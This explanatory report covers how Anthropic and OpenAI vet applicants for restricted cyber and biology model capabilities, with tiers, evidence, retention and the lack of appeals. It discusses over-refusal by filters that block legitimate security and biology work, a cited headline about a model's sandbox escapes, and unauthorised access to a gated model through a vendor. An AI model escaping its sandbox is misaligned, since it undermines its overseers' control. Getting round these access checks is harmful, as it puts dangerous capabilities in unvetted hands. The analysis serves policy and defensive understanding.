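# How applications, refusals and appeals work in vetted-access programmes for dangerous AI capabilities

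## What is a vetted-access programme, and why does one exist?

In a vetted-access programme, an AI developer gives restricted capabilities of its models only to applicants who pass a review. The American developers Anthropic and OpenAI both started such programmes in 2026, first for cybersecurity and then for biology. By then their models could find and exploit software flaws so well that neither company wanted to give that ability to everyone with an account, but people who repair software had an obvious use for it.

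### Why the words of a request are not enough

A penetration tester is a specialist whom organisations pay to break into their systems and report the weak points. A tester might give a model the code of a hospital's login page and ask for a working exploit, a program that uses a flaw in the code to break in. A criminal who has the same code could type nearly the same request.

No filter that sees only the text can separate these two people, however good it is. By Bayes' rule:

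odds that the sender is a criminal, after reading = odds before reading × (chance that a criminal writes this text ÷ chance that a tester writes it)

If criminals and testers write the same words, the fraction in brackets is 1 and the odds stay the same. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the simple example of "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could lead to a responsible repair or a break-in. Real requests do differ a little, and a long session gives a filter more evidence, since a criminal may accidentally reveal a target or ask how to hide the intrusion. But a careful criminal can also claim that the hospital has authorised the test. Who the person is, who employs them and who owns the system do distinguish a tester from a criminal, but somebody has to check these facts outside the conversation.

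These capabilities are dual use, meaning they can be used for both protection and attack or, in biology, for both research and harm. Cycode, a security vendor that joined Anthropic's programme, describes two classes of activity that Anthropic blocks. The first, such as writing ransomware or stealing data in bulk, has almost no defensive purpose, so Anthropic blocks it for everyone. The second, such as exploiting a vulnerability, has a clear defensive purpose as well as a criminal one, so Anthropic can lift the block for users it has vetted.

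A model's safeguards are the refusals and automated filters that stop it from helping with dangerous requests. The developer trains the model itself to refuse, while the filters are separate software that screens the traffic. Anthropic sets the filters on its public models conservatively, so that they stop most cyber work, according to its *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). This causes false blocks, where a safeguard stops a legitimate request. By August 2026 many defenders were meeting high refusal rates across the leading models, as Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported. One security researcher, Helton, described being blocked in Anthropic's coding tool in *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*. The error message linked to an application form, and Anthropic approved the researcher for dual-use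 work a few days later. This is one person's experience, but it shows what the programmes are for, because the application gave Anthropic a way to check who was asking, which the filter could not do.

### Withholding a model, or loosening its safeguards

A developer can withhold a whole model from general release, as Anthropic did in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model was better than all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Its finds included a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for tight security. The flaw let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. Anthropic had no safeguards it trusted to catch the most dangerous outputs of such a model, so it offered the model only to selected organisations.

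The alternative is to release a model to everyone with its safeguards on, and loosen them for approved users. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model whose hacking skills it had also tried to limit during training. It launched the model with automatic blocks on high-risk cyber requests, and invited security professionals to apply to have them loosened.

How much more an approved user can do depends on which safeguard the developer loosens. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports an internal test of advanced requests, such as building a chain of exploits or bypassing a login check. GPT-5.6 Sol, a general model, completed 1.5% of them. With Daybreak Blue, an approval that removed the external filters, the same model completed 2.0%. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained for security work and offers only under the stricter Daybreak Red approval,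 completed 95.0%. On these requests, then, nearly all the resistance came from the model's own training rather than the filters. But the test covered the most aggressive kind of work, so it is weak evidence of how much Blue helps with incident response or checking a patch, for which OpenAI recommends it.

Anthropic has since combined the two forms. Its public Claude Fable 5.2 and gated Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, and their scores differ because Fable's safeguards intervene on some tasks. Anthropic therefore now restricts access to a safeguard setting more than to a separate model.

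A provider can also let people benefit from a model without vetting each of them. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that direct access is the riskiest situation, because a malicious user can steer the model. A customer who receives only a suggested patch cannot prompt the model at all. Anthropic's scanning product, Claude Security, has run on Mythos-class models in this way since 21 August 2026. This suits an organisation that wants its own code fixed, but it would not help the hospital's tester, who needs the exploit.

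### The life of a case

Suppose the tester works for a small security firm that applies to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program. The stages below follow the rules in *Cyber Verification Program*, as updated on 6 October 2026.

An administrator of the firm's account files one application for the whole organisation. The application describes the firm's security work and names the access tier the firm wants. A tier is a level of approval that determines which safeguards Anthropic relaxes and for whom. Offensive testing falls under the middle tier, Red Team Access. Nobody can edit or cancel the application after the administrator submits it.

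The identity check comes next. The firm supplies its legal name, address and registration number. The applicant needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. The firm also attests, or formally states, that it meets certain conditions, such as running background checks on staff. A reviewer may or may not verify these statements.

Somebody then adjudicates the application, which means deciding it by applying stated criteria to the evidence. Anthropic aims to do this within two days for the lowest tier, Defense Access, and within two weeks for Red Team Access, though it warned in October that heavy demand was slowing Red Team reviews. The highest tier, Specialized Access, has no target time, and the US government takes part in the review. Applicants receive the decision by email. A firm that asks for a high tier but qualifies only for a lower one gets the lower one while the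 review continues.

An approved tester may not have usable access right away. On business accounts, an administrator must first assign the access, and on cloud providers, Mythos models become available about five business days after approval. The delay that matters to an applicant is therefore latency, the time from a complete application to usable access.

Approval comes with conditions. Red Team Access covers at most 75 users and, by default, only work on the firm's own systems. The firm needs a second approval to test its client, the hospital. Anthropic also requires most participants to let it retain their data so it can monitor for misuse, and human reviewers check what its automated systems flag. If Anthropic sees activity that breaks its policies, it may narrow access or withdraw it (revocation) at any time in its sole discretion.

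An appeal, in which someone with the power to reverse the decision reviews it, would be the last stage, but the October rules do not mention one. A refused applicant can reapply after seven days, which Anthropic recommends if something has changed or the evidence is stronger. Reapplying helps a firm that uploaded the wrong certificate more than one whose evidence was sound the first time, because the new application starts afresh and nobody has to ask whether the earlier decision was a mistake. The rules also do not promise a statement of reasons, a written explanation of why Anthropic refused the application or removed the access.

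Reviewers can make two kinds of error. A wrong refusal turns down an applicant who would have used the access legitimately, and a wrong approval admits one who goes on to misuse it. Both are errors about a person or an organisation. False blocks are errors about individual requests, and approved users can still run into them. Given the same evidence, a stricter reviewer will make more wrong refusals and fewer wrong approvals. Only better evidence reduces both, and gathering it takes time. Wrong refusals are also harder to notice. Monitoring or an attack may reveal a wrong approval, but a wrongly refused defender goes back to the public model, and a flaw may stay open longer with nothing to connect it to the decision.

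People who would misuse a model can also get access even when reviewers make no mistakes. Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy* reports that at least one group obtained Mythos Preview without authorisation through one of Anthropic's vendors.

### How the programmes grew, February to November 2026

The programmes followed a rapid rise in AI models' abilities. In a capture-the-flag challenge, the solver breaks into a practice system to retrieve hidden text. OpenAI's models scored 27% on these challenges in August 2025 and 76% that November, according to *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (OpenAI, 2025).

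OpenAI moved first, opening Trusted Access for Cyber as a pilot on 5 February 2026 alongside GPT-5.3-Codex, with $10 million in usage credits for defensive work. It conceded that such restrictions had historically hindered good-faith users.

Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on 7 April. Its launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software received Mythos Preview. The organisations, about 50 in all, shared up to $100 million in credits. The Cyber Verification Program followed with Opus 4.7 on 16 April. ForkLog's *Anthropic rolls out Claude Opus 4.7 for advanced development* also reported that OpenAI had launched GPT-Rosalind, a reasoning model for biology, which extended restricted access to a second field.

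Also in April, OpenAI expanded its pilot to what it called thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams, and gave the top tier its own model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI opens its cybersecurity model to thousands of defenders*. A successor, GPT-5.5-Cyber, entered limited preview on 7 May, according to OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026).

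On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Glasswing, bringing the total to roughly 200, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Mythos access to quadruple to about 200 Glasswing partners* (2026). By then, the first members had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. The new members came from more than 15 countries and from industries with few members in the first group, such as power, water and healthcare. All met the test in Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic. Anthropic estimated that for most of them, such an attack could affect more than 100 million people.

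Over the summer, US export controls temporarily interrupted access to the next model, Mythos 5. In August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that a forthcoming model, Astra, had reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in its own risk framework, and delayed the release. Days later, on 10 August, it divided its programme into Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Anthropic introduced its programme's three tiers on 6 October, and Glasswing's members began moving into the highest.

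### Invitation and open application

Anthropic began Glasswing with partners it chose, and Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* described the organisations that joined in June as invited too. Open-source maintainers, though, could ask for access through a separate scheme. OpenAI began Trusted Access for Cyber by letting individuals verify themselves on a web page and companies request access through a sales contact, and it reserved invitations for the most permissive tier. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) states the principle that capabilities should reach defenders broadly, but that access should scale with trust, validation and safeguards.

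Invitation has advantages when a model is new and the safeguards are not ready. Fifty organisations are few enough to check closely, and when one of them fixes a flaw in an operating system or a browser, the fix protects everyone who runs that software. But an organisation that Anthropic never thought of has no application on file and no refusal to contest, so no count of wrong refusals will include it. Just Security pointed to schools, hospitals and utilities without the money for strong defences, and to European governments that asked why a private American company was making choices that so affected their security. The June expansion addressed part of this complaint.

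Invitation is less suitable in the longer run because so many defenders may need access. Anthropic itself expected that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would need the most advanced tools, and that other developers would have models of Mythos's class within six to twelve months. If that is right, a closed list gives defenders a head start but soon becomes too short. Anthropic's own widening of access supports this. By October, an independent bug hunter could apply for a tier that includes Mythos models, which had been open to about 50 organisations six months earlier.

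### What is gated in December 2026

Two more gated models arrived in November. In *GPT‑6 Cyber*, OpenAI introduced the model of that name on 5 November, and Kovacs (2026) reported Anthropic's release of Mythos 5.2 on 10 November in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*. The table combines Anthropic's current programme rules with OpenAI's end-of-November list of Daybreak models.

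| Model | Without approval | With approval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.2 and 5.1 | No access | Every tier of the Cyber Verification Program; vetted life scientists can apply for 5.2 separately |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 | Available, with most cyber work blocked | Fewer blocks, depending on the tier |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | Daybreak Red plus a separate approval for this model |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | Daybreak Red |
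| GPT-5.5-Cyber | No access | Existing approved customers only, until OpenAI removes it from its programming interface on 1 February 2027 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | Available with standard safeguards | Fewer refusals under Daybreak Red only |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and Terra | Available with standard safeguards | Fewer refusals under Daybreak Red, or for Blue users inside an organisation that also holds Red |
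| GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Sol | Available with standard safeguards | Fewer refusals under Daybreak Blue or Red |

Individuals cannot apply for Daybreak Red. An independent researcher with Blue approval therefore gets fewer refusals on OpenAI's older general models but faces the same safeguards as the general public on GPT-6.2.

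## What must an applicant to a cyber programme show?

Anthropic and OpenAI both ask who an applicant is, what security work they do and how well they protect their accounts. Anthropic publishes lists of the documents it accepts, so a firm can judge roughly whether it is likely to qualify before it applies. OpenAI specifies hardware and account settings precisely but gives only general factors for judging the applicant.

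### Anthropic's three tiers

The table shows the rules that Anthropic introduced for its Cyber Verification Program on 6 October 2026. Multi-factor authentication (MFA) is a sign-in that requires a second proof of identity besides the password. An API key is a string of characters that a customer's software uses like a password to access the model.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
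|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Incident response, malware analysis, building attack detection, checking whether a suspected flaw is real | Authorised penetration testing, imitating known attackers, writing exploits and offensive tools | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids, flight systems and interbank transfers; research into the most severe techniques |
| Who may apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations only | Organisations only |
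| Evidence, besides identity and a description of the work | None listed | Proof of competence and, for some applicants, of authority to test; the list depends on the kind of organisation | Authority to test such systems, and details of the work that Red Team Access does not allow |
| Security controls the applicant attests to | MFA; a seven-day limit on API keys | Phishing-resistant MFA; a seven-day limit on API keys; company-domain accounts; devices the organisation controls; limits on outbound network traffic; background checks | Everything in Red Team Access, plus single sign-on and managed devices with malware protection |

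Some uses remain off limits in every tier, including extortion, election interference, physical damage and the mass destruction of data.

For Red Team Access, an established testing firm needs only one proof in its own name: a recent credit in the CVE catalogue (the public register of software flaws), authority to assign CVE numbers, full membership of FIRST (an international association of incident-response teams), or a testing accreditation such as CREST.

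An in-house red team, which attacks its employer's systems to test them, must supply more evidence. The employer must prove that it runs a security programme, for example with a current ISO/IEC 27001 certificate or a paid bug bounty (rewards for people who report flaws) that is at least 12 months old. The team gives its name, leader and approximate size, and confirms that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. It then shows its competence through certifications, public research or a redacted test report. Government red teams must provide the same evidence, except the proof of a security programme. If an organisation relies on outside testers, the testing firm must submit its own application.

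Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently, such as a public registry or a certificate issuer's own page. A LinkedIn profile or a screenshot is usually not enough. Anthropic may still turn down an applicant who has everything on the relevant list.

The US government takes part in every Specialized Access review, but Anthropic does not name the agency in its programme rules or explain whether the government can veto an applicant. Members of Project Glasswing move into this tier, the most permissive one, without a new approval for current models, according to an earlier October version of the rules. Not all of the tier's first members therefore went through the application that newcomers now face. Anthropic also said it was working with the government to make more organisations eligible, in the US and abroad.

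The same October version listed considerations that an applicant cannot settle by submitting documents. Anthropic looks at the laws of the place where an organisation operates, and at the risk that someone could divert its access or force it to hand that access over. It is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law-enforcement customers, because those customers are more likely to use the capabilities for other purposes. A competent and honest firm could therefore fail because of where it operates or who its customers are.

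### Keys, stored data and work for customers

From 15 December 2026, Anthropic will require phishing-resistant MFA for Defense Access and stop accepting static or long-lived API keys. Ordinary MFA often relies on a code sent by text message, which an attacker can trick someone into typing on a fake sign-in page. A hardware key or passkey prevents this because it responds only to the genuine site. Anthropic recommends replacing API keys with Workload Identity Federation, in which a customer's server proves its identity through a system the customer already uses and receives a short-lived credential.

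The rules on API keys for Red Team Access are inconsistent. An applicant attests that it replaces its keys at least every seven days, but the set-up instructions for Anthropic's developer console require these customers to turn API keys off. A firm that plans to connect its own tools to the model would be wise to assume it cannot use keys.

Anthropic says it requires participants to accept data retention, which lasts 30 days by default for Mythos models. This matters to testers because their prompts may contain a client's passwords or details of an unfixed flaw. Organisations already exempt from retention on Anthropic's most capable models can keep the exemption for internal work. Anthropic is also preparing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a system that will run automated monitoring on data that stays in the customer's own cloud storage.

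The default limit to an organisation's own systems applies in every tier, though participants may also look for flaws independently under a bug bounty's rules. The second approval, for customer work, covers only one service or product at a time. Anthropic distinguishes three arrangements:

- In a managed service, the firm's own staff operate the model. The customer gets finished work that the staff have reviewed, and never prompts the model or sees its raw output.
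- In a constrained product, such as a scanner, customers use something the firm built but cannot direct the model or see its raw output. Anthropic accepts these applications only for Defense Access, and data retention must be on.
- In an unconstrained product, customers may be able to prompt the model themselves. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for these.

The rules follow from Anthropic's view that the main danger is a malicious user steering the model directly. They are slightly looser than in early October, when Anthropic was taking applications only for managed services. A firm that serves customers without approval can lose its place in the programme.

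### OpenAI's Blue and Red approvals

Daybreak Blue covers roughly the same work as Anthropic's Defense Access, and Daybreak Red covers penetration testing, exploit development and advanced vulnerability research. OpenAI recommends that most security teams start with Blue. It says it considers the applicant's identity and trustworthiness, the risk, the intended use, and the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". That last factor presumably helps the maintainer of a widely used program more than a consultant with a few local clients. For Red, OpenAI publishes no list of certificates and accreditations like Anthropic's, so a testing firm has little basis for predicting whether it will be approved.

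To apply for Blue, an individual must be at least 18, have a paid plan and be in a region where OpenAI offers the programme. Before the identity check, the applicant must turn on Advanced Account Security, a setting that requires at least two secure sign-in methods and disables passwords and texted codes. One of the methods must be a physical security key that meets FIDO2, a standard for signing in without a password. The applicant then verifies their identity and selects the key they will use for Daybreak. OpenAI warns that someone who completes all these steps may still not be approved.

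Since 1 October 2026, OpenAI has required all individual users to have a hardware key. It announced the rule in August with a start date of 1 September. A passkey on a phone or in a password manager does not count, because the user could copy or sync it to another device. OpenAI accepts only keys that have current FIDO2 certification and never release the secret stored inside them. During registration, the key must also send signed information about its model so that OpenAI can confirm the hardware is what it appears to be. Users can lose approval if they later turn the security setting off or no longer have a qualifying key on the account.

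OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* sets out a different route for organisations. Any employee can start the application, but an administrator must submit it. Persona, an identity-verification company, then emails the organisation's contact to check the business. OpenAI does its own eligibility and suitability checks and decides separately on Blue and Red. A large contract does not guarantee approval. An organisation with Red must enforce single sign-on, where staff reach every service through one company login that an administrator can shut off.

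OpenAI verifies that an organisation with the extra approval for GPT-6 Cyber has the required security set-up before the organisation can use the model. By default, an organisation that connects its own software to the model must also register the internet addresses it will use, so that a stolen key would not work from elsewhere. OpenAI says projects exempt from data storage generally also need a system called Private Safety Processing. Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI handles data retention separately from approval for the programme, and customers who want an exemption must request it.

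Penetration-testing firms may not be able to use Daybreak for client work. OpenAI lets approved users test systems they do not own if they have explicit permission, and Red is partly intended for penetration testing. But the onboarding guide allows access only for internal security work and excludes "externally offered security services", which is what a testing firm sells. OpenAI directs businesses with outward-facing work to its Daybreak Partner Program. In August, Axios named Accenture, IBM, CrowdStrike, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks among the companies that could build the models into their products and managed services. A small testing firm should ask OpenAI whether client work is allowed, and get the answer in writing, before using Red for a client.

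Customers who use a cloud provider must still go through Anthropic's or OpenAI's review. Those who use Claude on Google Cloud or Amazon's cloud link their accounts to Anthropic's portal and apply there, and OpenAI must approve anyone who uses Daybreak through Amazon.

### A three-person firm applies for Red Team Access

Suppose the tester who wants to examine the hospital's login page works at a three-person firm. The firm has no CVE credit, accreditation or FIRST membership, so Anthropic's list for smaller testing firms applies, and the firm needs every item in the table. The entries in the right-hand column are estimates, except for the model prices and Anthropic's one-week target.

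| What the firm must produce | What it costs |
|---|---|
| An account on Anthropic's developer console or its Enterprise plan, applied for by an administrator | Little time, then usage charges: Mythos 5.2 starts at $8 per million tokens (short pieces of text) sent to the model and $40 per million it writes |
| The firm's legal name, address and registration number, and the applicant's photo ID | Minutes, if the papers are in order |
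| A business registration at least one year old | Nothing for an older firm; a new one can only wait |
| Public information about its testing services | A few hours, since a page on the firm's own website will do |
| At least two testers with offensive security certifications, such as OSCP or GPEN | Exam fees and usually weeks or months of study, unless they already hold them |
| A redacted statement of work, a test report or a client reference from the past 12 months | A recent client, and perhaps a conversation about confidentiality |
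| An attestation to the six security controls for Red Team Access | Security keys, company devices, network configuration and background checks for three people |
| A separate approval to test for clients, with a security contact and a company officer who signs off | More paperwork and about another week |

Applying appears to be free, since Anthropic described the programme as free before the October revision and the current rules list no fee. Most of the expense comes from the certifications and security controls, and it varies widely. If two of the three testers are already certified and the firm already manages its laptops, it could probably assemble the application in a few days. If only one is certified, the firm cannot use this route until a colleague passes an exam.

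The firm's work also has to fit the terms of its approval. As a managed service, it could give the hospital a finished report on the login page's weak points, but it could not let the hospital's own staff question the model. It would also have to tell the hospital that Anthropic may keep the prompts for 30 days, and the hospital may refuse.

Oddly, a single recent CVE credit would replace the one-year registration, the public description, both certifications and the record of past work, even if the flaw was in an obscure program. The firm might earn a credit with Anthropic's help, because the Defense Access it may receive while the Red Team review continues covers independent bug-bounty research and checking whether a suspected flaw is real. If the firm used that access to find and report a flaw in someone's product, the resulting credit in its own name would qualify it for the shorter list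 of requirements. Anthropic does not suggest this route, but the published rules do not prevent it.

### Which of this evidence bears on misuse?

Evidence about an applicant, like the wording of a request, lowers the odds of misuse only if people who intend misuse are less able to produce it than honest applicants. Suppose that 60% of honest small firms can show two certified testers, and 20% of firms that intend misuse can. Requiring two testers then cuts the odds of misuse among the remaining applicants to a third, but it also turns away 40% of the honest firms. If criminals can hire certified testers as easily as anyone else, the requirement still turns away those honest firms and leaves the odds unchanged. These percentages are invented, and neither company's programme rules contain real ones.

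Certifications, CVE credits, published research and accreditations measure competence. Requiring them would keep out unskilled criminals, who may have the most to gain from a model that does the difficult part, but skilled criminals could pass the same exams. Competence probably matters more for preventing accidents, because these models act on real systems and an experienced tester is more likely to notice when a model goes outside the agreed target. OpenAI advises Daybreak users to isolate the model from production systems and define which actions it may take, and doing either well requires some expertise.

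Identity checks reveal little about intentions, since a person with bad ones can have a valid passport. They are more useful if an approved user attacks someone, because the developer can give investigators a name and the attacker will find it harder to come back under another account. A determined group can still recruit someone with a clean record or buy an existing company, so the one-year registration rule makes a front company harder to use but doesn't rule it out. Persona checks businesses for Daybreak, and Forrester's *Anthropic’s Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification* reported that Anthropic uses it too, so a forged document that gets past Persona might work at both developers.

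Account security, by contrast, protects against people who never applied. An honest firm can have its password stolen, and the thief then has whatever access the firm has. The group that reached Mythos Preview without authorisation went through one of Anthropic's vendors. Hardware keys, short-lived credentials and registered internet addresses all make a stolen login less useful, whether or not the account's owner is honest. They are also the easiest conditions to enforce. OpenAI verifies the make of a security key cryptographically, whereas Anthropic has only the firm's attestation that it ran background checks. Those checks may well catch a dangerous employee at an honest firm, but a firm that intends misuse will attest to checks it never made.

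Authority to test comes closest to separating the hospital's tester from a burglar, because the hospital agreed to the test. It is hard to check at the time of application because most of the tests haven't happened yet. Anthropic accepts an in-house team's confirmation that someone approves each test, and it asks a small firm for evidence of one past job. Neither company's published application list includes the written permission of each future client. A client reference is probably the strongest item on the small firm's list, since a reviewer can telephone the client and a fraudulent firm would need an accomplice to answer. But Anthropic will accept a redacted report or statement of work instead. A dishonest applicant could fabricate either one, and the reviewer couldn't check it with the client if the client's name was blacked out.

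Developers most want to know an applicant's purpose, but at the application stage they have mainly the applicant's own description of it. OpenAI acknowledges in its application form, *Request Daybreak Access*, that asking for identification and a professional use case will not prevent all misuse, and it also relies on the model's other safeguards. Only what a user does after approval can show whether the description was true. Anthropic's retention rule therefore bears more directly on misuse than most of the documents do, since reviewers can use the stored prompts to compare what the applicant said it would do with what it did. They usually make that comparison after the model has answered, so it can stop continuing abuse more reliably than it can prevent the first instance.

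## How is access to advanced biology capabilities decided?

OpenAI and Anthropic decide who gets access to advanced biology capabilities mainly by judging the organisation a scientist works for. But in cybersecurity, an individual bug hunter can apply to either company.

### OpenAI's three routes

OpenAI has restricted biology answers since July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent, the first model it rated "High" for biological risk. Organisations can now ask for fuller help in three ways.

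The broadest is trusted access to OpenAI's mainline models, the general ones that anyone can use with standard safeguards. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* sets four requirements:

- a complete and accurate application
- proof of the applicant's identity, affiliation and authority to apply
- a research purpose that fits the institution's mission
- willingness to supply more documents, both before approval and afterwards

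Acceptable purposes include drug and vaccine development, genomics, public health, supervised teaching and "life-sciences diligence", which presumably means examining a biotech company before investing in it. The customer may do only the work described in its approved application.

To guard against misuse by the customer's own staff, OpenAI's terms also cover channels for reporting misconduct, insider-risk controls such as periodic access reviews, and a named person who watches for insider threats and oversees use of the programme. The customer must report any suspected misuse or unauthorised access within 24 hours. OpenAI can suspend or end access at its sole discretion, without a refund, and the terms mention no appeal.

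OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, a help page current in June 2026, describes a narrower arrangement. The programme was for selected institutions that already had a service agreement, which asked their account representative for an application. OpenAI said it weighed "a range of governance and safety indicators" and named biosafety controls (the practices that stop organisms infecting staff or escaping), security controls and the intended use. It gave no minimum standard for any of them. Approved users got more detailed answers on dual-use topics, but OpenAI still blocked help with weapons.

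Organisations can ask for access to GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's most capable biology model, which it launched in April. By December 2026, OpenAI's *Rosalind* advertised expanded access for "eligible organizations". Anyone who wants to connect the model to their own software must pass an eligibility review and get organisational approval.

The Rosalind Biodefense programme gives free use of GPT-Rosalind to projects such as outbreak modelling, early detection and vaccine development. According to OpenAI's *Rosalind Biodefense Program*, applicants describe their team, plan, budget and how they will share their results. They answer questions on responsible use, security and their readiness. OpenAI gives priority to projects with a clear plan for sharing, which puts companies that depend on secret designs at a disadvantage. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* lists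 Fourth Eon Biosecurity, which screens orders for synthetic DNA, among the first members. Selected US government and allied partners have a separate request route.

OpenAI reviews biodefense proposals as they arrive and says it will contact applicants who qualify. It does not give the others detailed feedback, but they may submit a revised proposal. Because OpenAI sets no deadline for its decisions, applicants who have heard nothing cannot tell whether they have been refused or are still under review.

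### Anthropic's biology block and the way around it

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. An automated filter, called a classifier, detects these questions and passes them to Claude Opus 5, which is less capable in biology. Anthropic calls this a fallback. Anthropic knew the block would catch many harmless questions, but its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months.

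As with exploits, useful and harmful biology can involve the same steps. To make a live vaccine, scientists have to grow the pathogen it protects against. The blood-pressure drug captopril came from research in which scientists isolated the snake venom components that make blood pressure drop sharply.

On 7 August 2026 Anthropic released a retrained classifier, after consulting outside experts and rewriting the rules that define what it should block. In Anthropic's tests, biology fallbacks to Opus fell by about 85%, which Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* later described as the drop for harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine. The change mostly helped clinicians and people asking about symptoms, lab results or coursework. Questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus, so a virologist may have noticed hardly any change. Anthropic said Fable was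 not yet usable for professional biology research.

Professional researchers need to join the Life Sciences Verification Program for access to advanced biology capabilities. Anthropic developed the programme with the US government. It relaxes the safeguards on research and development in the life sciences and leaves the rest in place. On 27 August Anthropic said it had enrolled the first participants. When it released Mythos 5.1 in September, Anthropic limited access to some US organisations and said it was working with the government to admit more, in the US and abroad.

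In November Anthropic opened applications for life scientists to use Mythos 5.2 through the programme, which also covers Opus and Sonnet models. The invitation describes those admitted only as vetted organisations, and includes no criteria, target time for decisions or procedure for refused applicants. Reviewers may look for similar things to those Anthropic checked in May 2025, when it exempted a few users from its filters. It checked by hand whether the organisation was legitimate, followed Anthropic's policies and protected its information. Anthropic's launch announcement does not explain whether US officials review individual applicants.

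A refused scientist can still use the public models, but professional questions to Fable go to Opus. How much a refusal limits their work depends partly on Opus's own safeguards. In a test of designing new proteins that bind to a chosen target, Anthropic reports 85.1% for Mythos 5.2 and 82.6% for Opus 5.5 without safeguards. For this kind of work, an exemption on Opus would be almost as useful as a place on Mythos. Exemptions exist outside the programme. In July, Anthropic (2026) offered rare-disease researchers and early-stage biotech companies up to $50,000 in credits, and said projects likely to trigger the biology classifiers might qualify for an exemption. That call closed on 2 August.

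Anthropic retains Mythos prompts by default, and the temporary exemption it describes for Mythos 5.2 is for customers of its cyber programme. A biotech company with unpublished molecules should therefore ask about retention before applying for access.

### How much do models help someone make a weapon?

Biosecurity researchers use the word "uplift" for what a person can do with an AI model beyond what they could do without it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a trial of uplift in a physical laboratory, which randomly assigned 153 novices to a group that could use AI models or a group that had only the internet. Their laboratory tasks together imitated reverse genetics, in which scientists produce a virus from its genetic sequence.

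In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet group, a difference that was not statistically significant. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group and 55.3% of the internet group succeeded, but this fell just short of statistical significance. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, and a value below 1 would mean that AI made success less likely.

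The percentages for the core tasks correspond to about four people in the AI group and five in the internet group. With so few finishers, the trial could have missed a large effect. Even if ten people in the AI group had finished, twice as many as in the internet group, an ordinary statistical test would not have found the difference significant. The result is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most novices into competent virologists, but much weaker evidence that the models gave no help.

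It is weaker still as evidence about present models, which are more than a year newer. In its *System Card* (2026), published on 1 September, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic thought, "with some uncertainty", that the model still could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. It relied on expert testing, automated evaluations and a tabletop exercise with PhD-level biologists, and did not publish an independent assessment of the judgement. None of this is a substitute for repeating the laboratory trial with a late-2026 model, so how much present models help novices is unknown.

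The trial also left out trained biologists, who may gain more. A professional laboratory can carry out a good design straight away, without the mistakes a novice can make even with a perfect protocol, such as contaminating the cells. Anthropic reports that nearly half of the proteins designed by Mythos 5.1 bound to their targets when two outside organisations tested them, compared with the usual 10–15%. If skilled people gain most, the applicants with the best scientific credentials could also do the most harm with access. Scientific competence is therefore poor evidence of safety, and reviewers need other evidence.

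### Why the companies vet institutions

A reviewer can check more about an institution than about an individual. Someone who asks how to make a virus grow better in human cells may be developing a vaccine, but a passport and a doctorate would not prove it. If the request comes from a vaccine institute, the reviewer can look up its research programme and funders, and ask whether its biosafety committee approved the experiment. An institution can also sign a contract, discipline a user and pay for damage. OpenAI requires customers to cover third-party claims if someone uses their access in breach of the terms.

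OpenAI verifies the person who applies but leaves much of the vetting of individual scientists to their employer, relying on it to run background checks where appropriate and to notice a dangerous colleague. Even a respectable university can misjudge an employee. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) describes five cases, disclosed by Anthropic in September, in which scientists used Claude for research that could have supported biological weapons. The cases do not prove that any of the scientists wanted a weapon, but they suggest that scientific credentials are not enough to rule out worrying use.

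Independent scientists fare worst, because without an institution they cannot show OpenAI an affiliation or a purpose that fits an institutional mission. Registering a company would meet the requirement on paper, but they would probably still lack oversight. It is less clear whether Anthropic accepts individuals, since it mentioned both vetted individuals and organisations in September but only organisations in November. Its grants of up to $50,000 per project are open to any researcher, but a grant alone does not lift the block, since Anthropic said in August that biologists and chemists would still be limited to Opus models for now.

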